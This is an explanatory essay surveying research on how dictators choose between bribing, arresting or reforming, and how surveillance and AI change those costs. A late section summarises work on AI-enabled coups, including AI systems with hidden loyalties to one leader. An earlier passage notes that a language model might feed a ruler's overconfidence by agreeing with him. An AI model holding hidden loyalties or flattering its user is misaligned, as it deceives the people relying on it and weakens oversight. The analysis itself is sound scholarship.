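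Xu expects better surveillance to increase targeted repression and reduce broad co-optation. A ruler who cannot identify radicals can still dissuade moderates from protesting by building a clinic or raising everyone's pension. Moderates settle for less than radicals, and officials can provide these benefits without knowing who the moderates are. The radicals remain hostile but can't mount a large protest alone. If surveillance lets the ruler identify the radicals, he can harass or detain them and spend less on everyone else.

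Suppose a mass protest would cost the mayor 400. A food voucher for the whole city costs 100 and prevents the protest by keeping the moderates at home. Arresting the radicals costs 40 but prevents the protest only if the police find them. With a 50 per cent chance of finding them, arrests cost 240 on average (40 plus half of 400). With a 95 per cent chance, they cost 60. Once the chance exceeds 85 per cent, arrests cost less on average than the voucher, so the mayor would switch to them.

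He could also use the information to pay the radicals. Suppose this costs 90, and there is a one in ten chance that they take the money and protest anyway.

| Chance of finding the radicals | Voucher for everyone | Arrest the radicals | Pay the radicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 240 | 310 |
| 95% | 100 | 60 | 148 |

Payment does badly in this example because the numbers are based on Xu's reasons for doubting it. He argues that radicals can cost far more to buy than to imprison, and that the total cost rises with each person bought. Selective benefits also anger people who are left out, as Pan found with Chinese welfare. Either side may also break the deal, and radicals are especially likely to because they dislike the regime so much.

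These reasons apply less well to organisers. Xu defines a radical by how much someone opposes the regime, whereas an organiser is someone others follow. The engineer may disagree with the mayor only about the tariff, and he would like to work at the utility anyway. Hiring three organisers also costs the same however many people are at the roadblock.

Xu acknowledges in a footnote that buying one person can work as well as repression, or better, if the effect spreads through that person's social network. He discounts this because evidence suggests that giving benefits to some people makes others angrier. But that evidence concerns welfare payments, and followers whose trusted leader tells them to go home may not react like people who resent a neighbour's payment. Followers can resent a deal too. Togo's opposition, for example, expelled Olympio for making one.

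Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that don't depend on oil or similar income. This excludes the Gulf monarchies, which can afford to give many citizens public jobs.

### Testing the theory on China's Golden Shield

In 1998, China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project, a national surveillance system for the police. Its first phase, completed in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports, and added software that searched websites for signs of unrest. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras, which were later equipped with facial recognition.

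Xu used data on about 2,860 counties and city districts, averaging about 500,000 residents each. County data are useful here because county governments pay for both local policing and local welfare, largely control their own budgets, and have leaders whose promotions depend on keeping order. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, so the system's cost doesn't inflate the counties' police budgets.

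The main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an outcome in counties with a completed system with the change in counties without one. If police spending rose by 30 per cent in the first group and by 20 per cent in the second, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. This accounts for lasting differences between counties, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system.

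For the first phase, Xu treated counties in about 40 prefectures as having completed systems, because the ministry had given those prefectures awards for their work on the project. For the second, he used about 660 pilot counties that received camera systems in waves in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

| Outcome | Years | Estimated effect of surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 1994–2007 | 4 to 12% more |
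| Welfare spending | 1994–2007 | 31 million yuan less per county each year |
| Agricultural spending | 1994–2007 | 10 million yuan less per county each year |
| Education spending | 1994–2007 | No clear effect |
| Political prisoners | 2006–2017 | About 0.1 more per county each year |
| Hospital beds | 2006–2017 | 2.4% fewer |
| Welfare centres and school pupils | 2006–2017 | No clear effect |

Welfare spending still grew in the counties with surveillance, but more slowly than the other counties' experience would predict. The average county had 0.13 recorded political prisoners a year, so 0.1 more is close to double. The result also held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where the police arrest far more activists than elsewhere.

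The prisoner result is the more convincing of the two main findings. The pilot counties were spread fairly evenly across the provinces, past arrests did not predict which counties became pilots, and arrests had followed almost the same trend in pilot and other counties before the pilots began. The number of prisoners in the two groups converged again by 2017. Xu suggests that officials may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but the data are not enough to tell which is right.

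The spending results depend on only two years of data (2006 and 2007) from after the first phase. A police force efficient enough to win an award may also have been good at obtaining money, although the two groups' security budgets had risen at similar rates before 2005. Some of Xu's measures of public benefits also capture co-optation only indirectly. He reports that grain output was about 5 per cent lower in counties with cameras, but a county building over its farmland would also grow less grain.

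Another possible explanation is that counties spent more on policing and had less left for welfare. Xu rejects this because spending on benefits fell by about 60 per cent more than security spending rose. He seems to reach this figure by including education, where the estimated fall could easily be due to chance. Security spending rose by roughly 29 million yuan, and welfare spending alone fell by only about 7 per cent more than that. A simple shift within the budget is therefore harder to rule out than he suggests.

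### The private deals missing from the county budgets

Xu's study measures broad co-optation through welfare and public services, so its outcomes would not capture a job for an organiser's nephew or a payment to a village leader. Welfare spending could fall because officials were arresting more people, or because they had learned whom to pay and no longer needed to please everyone. Xu concedes that he cannot rule out individually targeted benefits, but he takes the rise in arrests as a sign that governments mainly chose repression.

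More arrests do not necessarily mean fewer deals, because officials can use an arrest to start a negotiation. Some of the officials Lee and Zhang interviewed did this in the same years when Xu's prisoner data show arrests rising in the counties with cameras. If a human rights database listed an activist arrested for this purpose, Xu's data would include the arrest but not the deal that followed.

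Rulers can also use a list of opponents to take benefits away. Xu describes how Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million people who had tried to remove him from office, and in 2004 distributed the list across the bureaucracy in a searchable program called Maisanta. Officials could have used the list to offer some of these people jobs, but researchers later found that the earnings of those identified as opponents fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

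### Co-optation also gives rulers information

Xu treats information as something a ruler has before choosing between payment and arrest, but a ruler can also get it by co-opting people. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014), in *A Dictator's Toolkit*, find that dictators who co-opt people through parties and a legislature use less censorship but more torture and political imprisonment. They argue that these institutions draw opponents out of the general public, so the ruler can see who they are and how much support they have. The ruler then has less need for restrictions that anger everyone. But an opponent can also use a seat in parliament to build a following, which gives the ruler a reason to imprison that opponent.

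In the water dispute, the mayor might put twelve critics on an advisory board. By the third meeting, he would know which of them the others listen to, and he could give that person a better job or have her arrested. Joining the board makes an influential critic easier to identify, which gives her another reason to distrust the offer of a seat.

Rivera (2017), in *Authoritarian Institutions and State Repression*, studies legislatures and opposition parties separately. In data on non-democracies from 1976 to 2007, elected legislatures reduced repression and opposition parties increased it. Autocracies with both had less repression than those with opposition parties but no elected legislature. The disagreement may arise partly because Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied parties and legislatures as a joint sign of co-optation. Rivera argues that legislatures help prevent conflict, while parties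 help people mobilise against the ruler. If so, it matters whether the mayor's critics joined his board as individuals or as representatives of an organisation that can still fill the road.

### Digital control and older violence

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, find that when a dictatorship increased digital repression, torture and political killings tended to increase as well. Their index of digital repression combines experts' ratings of internet filtering, internet shutdowns, and the censorship and monitoring of social media. One might have expected digital surveillance to replace violence, since a government that can stop a protest early has no crowd to shoot at.

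They argue that digital tools help governments target the right people, which makes violence less likely to provoke a backlash. In Egypt, for example, the government installed software on dissidents' phones that let it read their files and emails and track their movements. These attacks began in 2016 and led to the arrest of at least 33 opposition figures.

The index is only a rough measure of how well a ruler knows his opponents. Shutting down the internet, for example, doesn't tell a government who organised a protest, and may even make it lose track of the organisers. The link with violence could also arise because a frightened government uses more of every kind of repression.

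Frantz and colleagues also found that digital repression slightly reduced protest. A one-unit rise, a fairly large change, lowered a dictatorship's chance of facing any protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58 per cent. When they followed the same regimes over time, they found no clear effect on whether a regime survived.

They add that the same technology makes rewards more precise. A city government could use linked records to decide who gets a passport, a job or a school place, and refuse them to someone who criticises it online. But they test only repression statistically, so they offer no evidence on whether rulers who know more about their opponents also co-opt more of them.

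### When technology helps both sides

In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021), Dragu and Lupu model a contest in which the same technological advance makes it easier both to organise a protest and to prevent one.

The government chooses how much effort, *r*, to put into stopping opponents before they organise. The opposition chooses how much effort, *p*, to put into organising. The government stops the opposition early with probability *S*(*r*). If it fails, the opposition brings the government down with probability *G*(*p*), so the government falls with probability [1 − *S*(*r*)] × *G*(*p*). Better technology makes any given level of effort easier for both sides.

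The government always represses more as technology improves, partly because repression becomes easier and partly because it expects opponents to use the technology too. The opposition may become more or less active, because organising is easier but the police are more likely to stop it before it achieves anything.

The table shows a simple case in which each side's probability of success equals its effort, and the cost of effort is effort squared divided by twice the level of technology.

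| Level of technology | Government's effort | Opposition's effort | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |

When the level of technology is low, improving it makes the government more likely to fall. At higher levels, the police stop most groups early and the opposition starts to give up. Different cost assumptions would move the turning point. In the general model, however, preventive repression rises even if the technology helps only the opposition, because the government responds to the greater danger.

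Dragu and Lupu warn that a fall in violence against protesters may therefore be a bad sign, if it happens because nobody has managed to organise a protest. For the same reason, studies that look only at movements large enough to be noticed will underestimate how much the technology helps rulers.

In Dragu and Lupu's model, the government has nothing to offer its opponents and chooses only how much to repress, so the model doesn't show that rulers prefer arrests to payments. Dragu and Lupu also define preventive repression to include identifying and tracking opponents, which a ruler has to do before he can buy them. If technology also made private deals cheaper, a government might do more surveillance and make fewer arrests.

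### Facial recognition and protest weather

The best evidence that AI itself reduces unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched records of unrest in China with government purchases of facial recognition. TerraDaily reports that the data included 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million government contracts.

Local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. This makes the technology's effect hard to measure, because the places with the most of it are also those where people protest most. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, such as thunder and rain, which affects whether people in a prefecture join in when unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China. They checked whether weather that usually favours unrest had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition.

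An increase of one standard deviation in past police purchases of facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather on protests by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras halved it. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other agencies, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments. But the estimate for facial recognition alone is somewhat uncertain, and the incidents come from news reports, which may miss many small protests.

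Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Beraja and colleagues could not observe what those officers did with the names they found. They mention identifying new faces in a protest, following suspicious people and deterring others from joining, and note that governments could use predictions to give people "targeted sticks and carrots." An organiser might stay at home on a day that favoured protest because she feared arrest or because she had just got a job.

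*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), notes that recorded dissent in China has kept rising while digital control has deepened. This is consistent with Beraja and colleagues' result, which compares unrest with what there would have been without the technology. For example, an economic slump could increase protest everywhere, and facial recognition could still make the increase smaller in some places. But the rise in dissent does suggest that finding people more easily has not removed their reasons to protest.

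### What other people learn from an arrest

An arrest may silence one person and provoke others. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes research on well-known online activists in Saudi Arabia. Those whom the state had imprisoned or tortured were less likely to criticise it after their release. But Google searches for their names rose when the arrests became known, and their followers became more hostile to the government.

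Jail can improve an opposition leader's reputation, while accepting a job from the government tends to damage it. A ruler who worries about creating martyrs therefore has a reason to pay well-known opponents, even if arresting them would be cheaper.

A ruler could also keep the arrests secret. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) models a regime that can make concessions to activists, repress them openly or repress them secretly. In the model, people who see concessions conclude that protest would be futile, because the activists are either satisfied or co-opted. People who see neither concessions nor repression can't tell whether anyone organised. Chinese officials could not count on visible concessions to calm people, because crowds there learned that bigger disturbances bring bigger settlements.

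Xu likewise expects rulers to publicise a few arrests as a warning and hide most of the rest. If people knew how many the police were detaining, they would hide their views more carefully, and the ruler would lose the information needed for targeted arrests. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called a version of this problem the dictator's dilemma, in which a more repressive ruler knows less about discontent and so becomes less secure. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) re-examines it with a formal model. When a regime is very repressive, the opposition is also unsure how popular the ruler is, so the loss of information may hurt both sides, and the police can still stop unrest before it spreads.

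Recent experiments suggest that surveillance makes people hide their views. In *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa found that people in Kazakhstan censored themselves when they had reason to think the state was monitoring them, and that the effect came mainly from those who follow foreign media. If these people are also more likely to become organisers, the ruler loses information about the people he would most like to find, whether to hire them or arrest them.

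The fear may not last. *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (2026) argues that monitoring in China makes people more compliant, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) use two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China to argue that resistance depends on how intrusive the surveillance is and whether people know that the state intends it for control. If exposed, a secret job offer based on someone's medical records might therefore cause more outrage than one based on an official's acquaintance with her.

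### Iran in January 2026

Iran shows how little surveillance may help once protest is widespread. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, women kept defying the code in public. They write that millions of people across all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979 in January 2026, and that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. They say the death toll, which is unconfirmed, may have exceeded 30,000.

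The cameras were used to detect uncovered hair, not to identify organisers, so their failure is only a partial test of whether AI can prevent an uprising. But better identification would probably not have been enough by then, because police can't arrest millions of people one at a time and no government has that many jobs to offer. Xu's theory doesn't cover this situation. He describes indiscriminate violence as a possible last resort for a regime close to collapse, because in more stable times it damages the economy, provokes further protest and can divide the elite.

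### Payment, arrest or both

A ruler's best choice depends on what the opponent wants and on how her followers would react. In the earlier example, when the mayor was very likely to find the radicals, arresting them cost him 60 on average and paying them cost 148. Suppose he instead faces organisers who would accept 10 in total, and there is a 20 per cent chance that arresting them would bring out the crowd anyway. With everything else unchanged, including the quality of his information, payment now costs 68 and arrest 136, so the mayor should pay.

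The table draws these conditions together. None of the studies tests them all, and the third column rests mainly on Lee and Zhang's interviews.

| | Favours payment | Favours arrest | Favours an offer backed by a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the opponent wants | Something the ruler can give her | The ruler's removal | Something the ruler can give her, but at a high price |
| Her followers | Would go home if she asked, or would protest if police took her | Would scatter without her and are unlikely to avenge her | Would go home if she asked, provided they don't learn of the threat |
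| The ruler's means | Spare jobs and money | Obedient police and courts | Obedient police and some jobs |
| What she has to believe | That he will keep paying | Nothing | That she will be safe if she accepts |

Threats can make opponents much cheaper to buy. Suppose the schoolteacher would accept a job only if it were worth at least 5 to her. If refusing also carries a 20 per cent chance of a prison sentence that she would pay 20 to avoid, her expected loss from refusing is 4, and she should accept a job worth only 1. This may be why officials who can both pay and threaten so often do both. A district with an empty stability fund can't afford generous offers, but its police can still make arrests.

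The threat works only if accepting the job removes the danger, so the commitment problem now applies to the teacher's safety as well as her salary. If she thinks the chance of prison is 20 per cent whether she accepts or refuses, the threat gives her no reason to take less, and she will again want 5. Better surveillance makes it easier for the mayor to carry out the threat, but it gives her no more reason to believe that he will leave her alone once she accepts.

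## Could automated co-optation become cheaper than reform?

Rulers who could have paid or arrested their opponents have sometimes reformed instead, by lowering prices, dividing up large estates or giving poor people the vote. Cheaper bribes would prevent such reforms only if rulers chose reform because buying off their opponents was too expensive or did not work.

### Why rulers ever reform

In the nineteenth century, rich elites in much of western Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who went on to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) attributes this to the threat of revolution. The elites could have offered money instead, but people expected the payments to stop once the danger had passed. With the vote, they could make sure the payments continued.

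In their model, the poor can threaten revolution only in some years, such as during a slump. The elite can tax itself and pay the poor in those years, but it stops paying once they can no longer revolt. The more often the poor expect to be able to threaten revolution again, the more a promise of future payments is worth to them.

Suppose returning to the old water price is worth 10 a year to a household, and the household values a gain next year at nine-tenths of the same gain now. Restoring the old price permanently is worth 100. If the council will keep the price down only in years when people could fill the road in protest, and they can do that one year in ten, the promise is worth 19. If they can do it eight years in ten, it is worth 82. A household that expects to gain 60 by fighting on would accept 82 but not 19. When people can rarely protest, the council therefore has to offer something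 more permanent.

Surprisingly, the model implies that a movement that is always well organised is less likely to win a share of power, because it can make the elite keep paying, which makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe. Its rulers created a welfare state but kept control of the government. Britain and France, where labour movements were weaker, extended the vote. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced a British reform in 1831, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

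However, the model leaves out targeted co-optation. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the government can't tax or pay particular people differently, and they treat all poor people as identical, so the model has no organisers for the elite to buy off. Their argument explains why a food voucher might not calm a crowd, but it doesn't show that giving jobs to three well-chosen organisers would fail. An organiser, too, may expect her salary to stop, but she can ask for more of it in advance.

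Rulers can sometimes reform without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how South Korea and Taiwan redistributed land because their governments feared a revolution encouraged by communist China. South Korea redistributed half of its agricultural land in 1949. Neither country became a democracy until much later. Land is probably a more believable concession than a yearly payment, because a government would have to drive farmers off their fields to take it back.

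Small concessions can also make unrest worse. *Democratization or Repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) models protesters who don't know whether the government is strong enough to defeat a revolt. Suppose they think it equally likely to be strong or weak. They would gain 10 from a successful revolt and lose 4 from a failed one, and the government offers them 2. If strong and weak governments would both make this offer, the protesters learn nothing from it about which kind they face. Revolting would still gain them 3 on average, which is more than the offer, so they revolt. The government may have to either repress them or make a concession large enough to satisfy them.

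Private offers to organisers avoid some of this danger because the crowd doesn't know that the government has started making concessions. But several hundred offers would be hard to keep secret.

### Fear, promises and mistakes

The evidence that fear leads to reform is stronger than the evidence that reform works as a believable promise. In *Workers of the world, unite!*, Aidt finds that extensions of the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938 are consistent with governments responding to the threat of revolution. The study measures this threat partly by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which a government could fear but had not caused.

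*Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory on Russia, where in 1864 the tsar created local assemblies that could levy taxes and pay for schools and health care. The law fixed the number of peasant seats in each of 365 districts, and peasants got fewer seats where they had rebelled more often between 1851 and 1863. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction about well-organised groups and contradicts most other theories.

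But Dower and colleagues found that unrest did less for schooling in districts without assemblies than in districts with them. If the seats worked as a guarantee of future spending, the reverse should have been true, because peasants without assemblies would have had to rely on the threat of revolt to get schools. The districts without assemblies included borderlands controlled by Polish Catholic nobles, so they may have differed in other ways too. Even so, the result is a problem for the part of the theory that explains why money alone fails.

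In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) doubts that most rulers who democratised chose to do so. He examined 270 episodes of democratisation since 1800 and found that Acemoglu and Robinson's account probably or very probably fitted about 5 per cent of them. Popular unrest preceded at least three-quarters of the episodes, but it often led to democracy in other ways, such as by overthrowing the ruler. He concluded that mistakes by the ruler or his allies had probably contributed to about 74 per cent of the episodes.

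In about 13 per cent of the episodes, rulers failed to make concessions that would probably have divided the opposition or won over new allies. King Louis-Philippe of France refused even a small extension of the vote in 1848 and lost his throne. Mali's Moussa Traoré told ministers who warned of unrest that they were "panicking for nothing," and refused even to make promises he could later have withdrawn. Both rulers misjudged the danger, and neither seems to have been short of money for concessions.

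If Treisman is right, AI could prevent more transitions by helping rulers avoid mistakes than by making bribes cheaper. A ruler who knew how angry people were could make an offer in time. But Louis-Philippe and Traoré ignored advisers who told them the truth, and they could have ignored an AI system too. Many of the mistakes came from overconfidence, which a language model might make worse if it agreed with whatever the ruler already believed.

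Treisman studied only cases in which democracy followed, so his figures don't show how often rulers make the same mistakes and survive. Mistakes are also easier to identify once their results are known. A change of regime is a much bigger step than a lower water price, which a ruler may grant deliberately because he can spare the money.

### What it might cost to buy a movement

A simple formula shows when buying organisers would cost less than reform:

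Yearly cost = N ÷ (1 − r) × (p + s) ÷ q

*N* is the number of organisers a government wants to win over. *r* is the number of new organisers who appear for each one it buys, and must be below 1. *p* is the inducement, *s* is the cost of search and negotiation for each offer, and *q* is precision, the share of people approached who are organisers. The formula assumes that everyone the government approaches accepts and gets paid, including those it approached by mistake.

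Suppose the water dispute has spread to every city in the country, and the water minister wants to win over 200 organisers. All the figures here are invented. If one new organiser appears for every two he buys, he has to buy another 100, then 50, then 25, and so on until he has bought 400. At a precision of 25 per cent, he has to pay four people to get one organiser.

| | By hand | Automated | Automated, with organisers replaced faster |
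|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers at the start (*N*) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| New organisers per one bought (*r*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Inducement (*p*) | $20,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Search and negotiation per offer (*s*) | $5,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Precision (*q*) | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Organisers bought in total | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Offers made | 1,600 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $12.4 million | $62 million |

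Suppose reform, which means restoring the old water price everywhere, would cost $30 million a year. Reform would then be cheaper than buying organisers by hand. Automated buying would be much cheaper than reform, but if organisers were replaced faster, it would cost about twice as much as reform.

Most of the saving comes from greater precision. If automation doubled precision and changed nothing else, the cost would fall from $40 million to $20 million. Cutting the inducement to $15,000 would by itself reduce the cost to $32 million, and cheaper search and negotiation would by themselves reduce it to $32.8 million. AI is suited to improving precision because it seems better at finding organisers than at working out what each would accept.

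The result depends even more on *r*. Buying organisers by hand costs less than the $30 million reform only if fewer than one new organiser appears for every three bought. With automation, it costs less until *r* reaches about 0.79. The cost then rises steeply, from $62 million at 0.9 to $124 million at 0.95. If *r* is 1 or more, the minister can never finish buying them. Nobody has measured *r* for a real movement, and it may change once people learn that organisers get paid, since payments can encourage more protest.

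The formula also assumes that all the replacements appear within a year. If *r* is 0.9 but each round of replacements takes two months, the minister buys about 940 organisers in the first year rather than 2,000. This costs about $29 million, slightly less than the reform. The remaining organisers appear in later years, when he also has to keep paying those he has already bought, though he might disregard these later costs if he expects to lose his post next year.

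### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes only money, but rulers may care more about power. Suppose the minister can keep the water price down only by giving an independent regulator control of it. If that control is worth $40 million a year to him because he uses it to reward friendly companies, the reform costs him $70 million in total. He would then rather pay organisers $62 million, even when they are replaced quickly.

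Reform can also bring benefits. Households may spend the money they save on other things, and the government may need fewer police on the roads. If these benefits are worth $20 million a year to the minister, the reform's net cost to him is $10 million, which is less than the cheapest option in the table for buying organisers. He gets no such benefit from paying organisers to stay quiet, unless some of them do useful work in their new jobs.

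A third omission is the risk of exposure, which grows with the number of people approached by mistake. Automation cuts that number from 1,200 to 400, but the number rises to 2,000 if organisers are replaced faster. After an exposure, the ruler may have to pay for the reform on top of the bribes.

The formula also leaves out refusals and arrest. Arrest may be cheaper than either bribes or reform for a minister who has the police and courts on his side.

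The formula is useful for showing which facts would matter, though for these reasons it can't predict what a real government would do. For example, a government that became twice as good at finding organisers would halve its costs, but a movement that raised *r* from 0.5 to 0.75 would double them again.

### Could AI make organisers easier to replace?

Movements can use AI too, and newcomers may gain the most from it. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) reports on a December 2024 workshop of activists, social scientists and technologists at Harvard. Some participants thought AI could suggest strategies to organisers based on libraries of past campaigns, mediate disputes, and make training in nonviolent resistance quicker and cheaper.

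A year later, the same research group held another workshop. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) describes models that could answer activists' questions about earlier movements or simulate how the authorities might respond to a plan. If the schoolteacher accepts a government job, for example, her replacement could use a chatbot to draft notices, draw up a rota and prepare for a meeting with the mayor. With that help, someone who has never organised anything might be able to take over within days.

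Movements can also use AI to stay in touch with supporters. Practitioners at the workshop had used chatbots to contact people, follow up and encourage them to carry out their plans. They were surprised that many people responded well even when they knew they were talking to a chatbot. A movement that used chatbots this way would lose fewer supporters while it looked for a new organiser.

Some activists and journalists have gone further and given AI a public role. In 2024, activists created an AI candidate for Belarus's parliamentary elections, and Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to report on repression. A government can't win over an AI newsreader with a job offer, but it can still look for the people who write the scripts.

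But AI may not be able to supply the skills that matter most. Chenoweth and colleagues write that workshop participants agreed AI can't replace the personal relationships on which movements depend. In the water dispute, a chatbot could do much of the schoolteacher's work on the message group and explain the tariff almost as well as the engineer does. It couldn't replace the shopkeeper, who can persuade the traders to close the market because they have known each other for years.

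This difference could undo much of the advantage. Suppose half of the 200 organisers do work that newcomers can easily learn with AI, so their *r* is 0.9. The other half are trusted local figures, whose *r* is 0.3. Buying both groups with the automated system would cost about $35 million, more than the reform. But if the movement can't act without the trusted figures, the minister can buy only them, for about $4.4 million. Even if he can identify them only half as precisely, he would pay about $8.9 million. To raise the cost of co-optation, the movement therefore has to make these trusted figures easier to replace.

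AI could also reduce the number of future organisers. Some participants in the 2025 workshop worried that software could take over the routine tasks through which people become skilled organisers, such as arranging meetings and calling volunteers. If that happens, a movement may cope well when its first few organisers leave, but a few years later have nobody with the experience to take over.

Many activists also lack the money and training to use these tools. CANVAS, which trains nonviolent activists, argues in *Closing the Gap* that they often wait a year or more after a technology becomes widely available before they get the support they need. In its survey of activists and partners, 97.1 per cent wanted to learn more about using AI in their work. The respondents already knew CANVAS, and their interest is not evidence that the tools work. CANVAS expects states to keep their advantage in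 money, data and computing power, but argues that movements can make up for some of it through skill and speed.

There is no direct evidence yet that AI raises *r*. The Harvard group planned to start a rigorous evaluation of promising tools in late 2026. The workshops relied on the experience of people already interested in AI, and many of the uses they discussed were ideas rather than established practice.

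Even a movement that replaced its organisers very quickly might not win a reform. By Acemoglu and Robinson's logic, people who can return to the streets at any time can rely on temporary benefits, because the ruler knows they will protest if he stops them. The minister might therefore stop buying off organisers and give every household a yearly voucher instead. Households would be better off and would have some power to keep the vouchers coming. But the minister would still control the price of water, much as Germany's rulers kept control of the government while paying for a welfare state.

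### If rulers no longer needed workers or soldiers

So far the minister has had a reason to pay people, because they could block roads, close markets or stop work. If AI and robots took over most jobs, strikes would do much less damage. If they also took over policing and fighting, a ruler might not need to fear a crowd at all.

Selectorate theory explains policy by how many supporters a leader needs. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith distinguish the "selectorate," the pool from which a leader can draw supporters, from the "winning coalition," the supporters he needs to stay in power. A leader with $100 million to spend can give each member of a coalition of 1,000 people $100,000. If he needs a million supporters, he can give them only $100 each, and they may prefer that he spend the money on clean water for everyone.

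People outside the coalition can still rebel. The leader can respond by improving public services or by restricting what the theory calls "coordination goods," such as a free press, freedom of assembly and easy communication, which help people to organise. Traders and workers also need to communicate, so these restrictions make people less productive and reduce tax revenue. A ruler who relies on oil or foreign aid loses very little revenue this way, so he is more likely to choose restrictions, especially if his coalition is small.

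An economy run largely by AI might give more rulers this choice. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an opinion article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, compares the AI boom to oil wealth because both can produce a large income with few workers. If data centres paid most of the taxes, the minister could shut down the protesters' message groups without losing much revenue. The comparison is incomplete, since private companies might own the data centres and could use their wealth against him. But he could tax or seize the data centres more easily than he could tax millions of households.

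Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, work and military service. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, states may become less responsive even if nobody plans it and no AI system rebels. Each step, such as a ministry replacing clerks to save money, could look reasonable but would reduce citizens' influence.

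Soldiers and police, by contrast, matter because they can refuse orders. Treisman found that rulers helped bring about roughly a quarter of the transitions he studied by avoidably alienating their army or security services. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this restraint, because a small group would no longer need many people to help it seize power. They are especially concerned about AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and leaders with exclusive access to the most capable AI.

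Hidden loyalties could also threaten the ruler. An engineer who maintained the army's drones might program them to obey someone else. The ruler would still have to keep such people loyal, so automation might only reduce the number of people he needs to buy off. In selectorate theory, members of a small coalition are more loyal when the leader can replace them from a large pool. Only a few people might understand the drones, so they would be hard to replace and could be very expensive to keep loyal, unless AI could also do their work.

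### Would a very rich ruler buy everyone or no one?

Extreme automation could make co-optation either more or less likely. A ruler whose machines produced enormous wealth could keep everyone comfortable for a tiny share of his income. But he would have less reason to pay them, because they could no longer threaten him.

Whether a ruler pays to keep everyone content depends on how quickly his wealth grows compared with how quickly the danger falls. Suppose he earns 100 a year and the payments would cost 20. Without them, he has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. His expected loss is 30, which is more than the payments cost, so he pays. Now suppose automation raises his income to 1,000 and reduces the danger to 1 per cent. His expected loss is only 10, so he stops paying, although he can afford the payments far more easily than before.

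| Ruler's income | Cost of keeping everyone content | Danger if he doesn't pay | Expected loss | Does he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 30% | 30 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1% | 10 | No |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1% | 100 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 10 | No |

The example assumes that people always want the same amount. They might want more when they see how rich the ruler has become, which would make paying them less attractive to him. The example also assumes that he is purely selfish. If payments cost him only 0.2 per cent of his income, as they do in the last two rows, he might make them out of kindness or a wish to be admired.

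Oil-rich states offer the closest historical test, and they suggest that wealth alone does not make rulers generous. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog ask why only some of these states provide generous welfare. Drawing on the history of Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, they argue that rulers turn to mass welfare when subversive movements threaten the system itself. In their global statistical tests, such threats increased welfare only in oil-rich countries, and only when the rebels wanted to take over the central government.

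This favours the prediction that rulers who have nothing to fear will not buy off everyone. Evidence from selectorate theory also supports it, since Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders with oil or aid were best equipped to survive revolutionary threats. But Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical method in the theory's main book left out relevant variables and biased its results. Coalition size may therefore explain less about how leaders govern than the theory suggests.

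Oil states also differ from the imagined future in that their rulers still need human soldiers and have never been rich enough for the cost of welfare to be trivial. If AI produced far greater wealth but rulers still faced some danger from disloyal engineers, foreign governments or citizens with their own AI systems, paying everyone could become the cheaper way to stay safe. Evidence from oil states can't show how likely that is.

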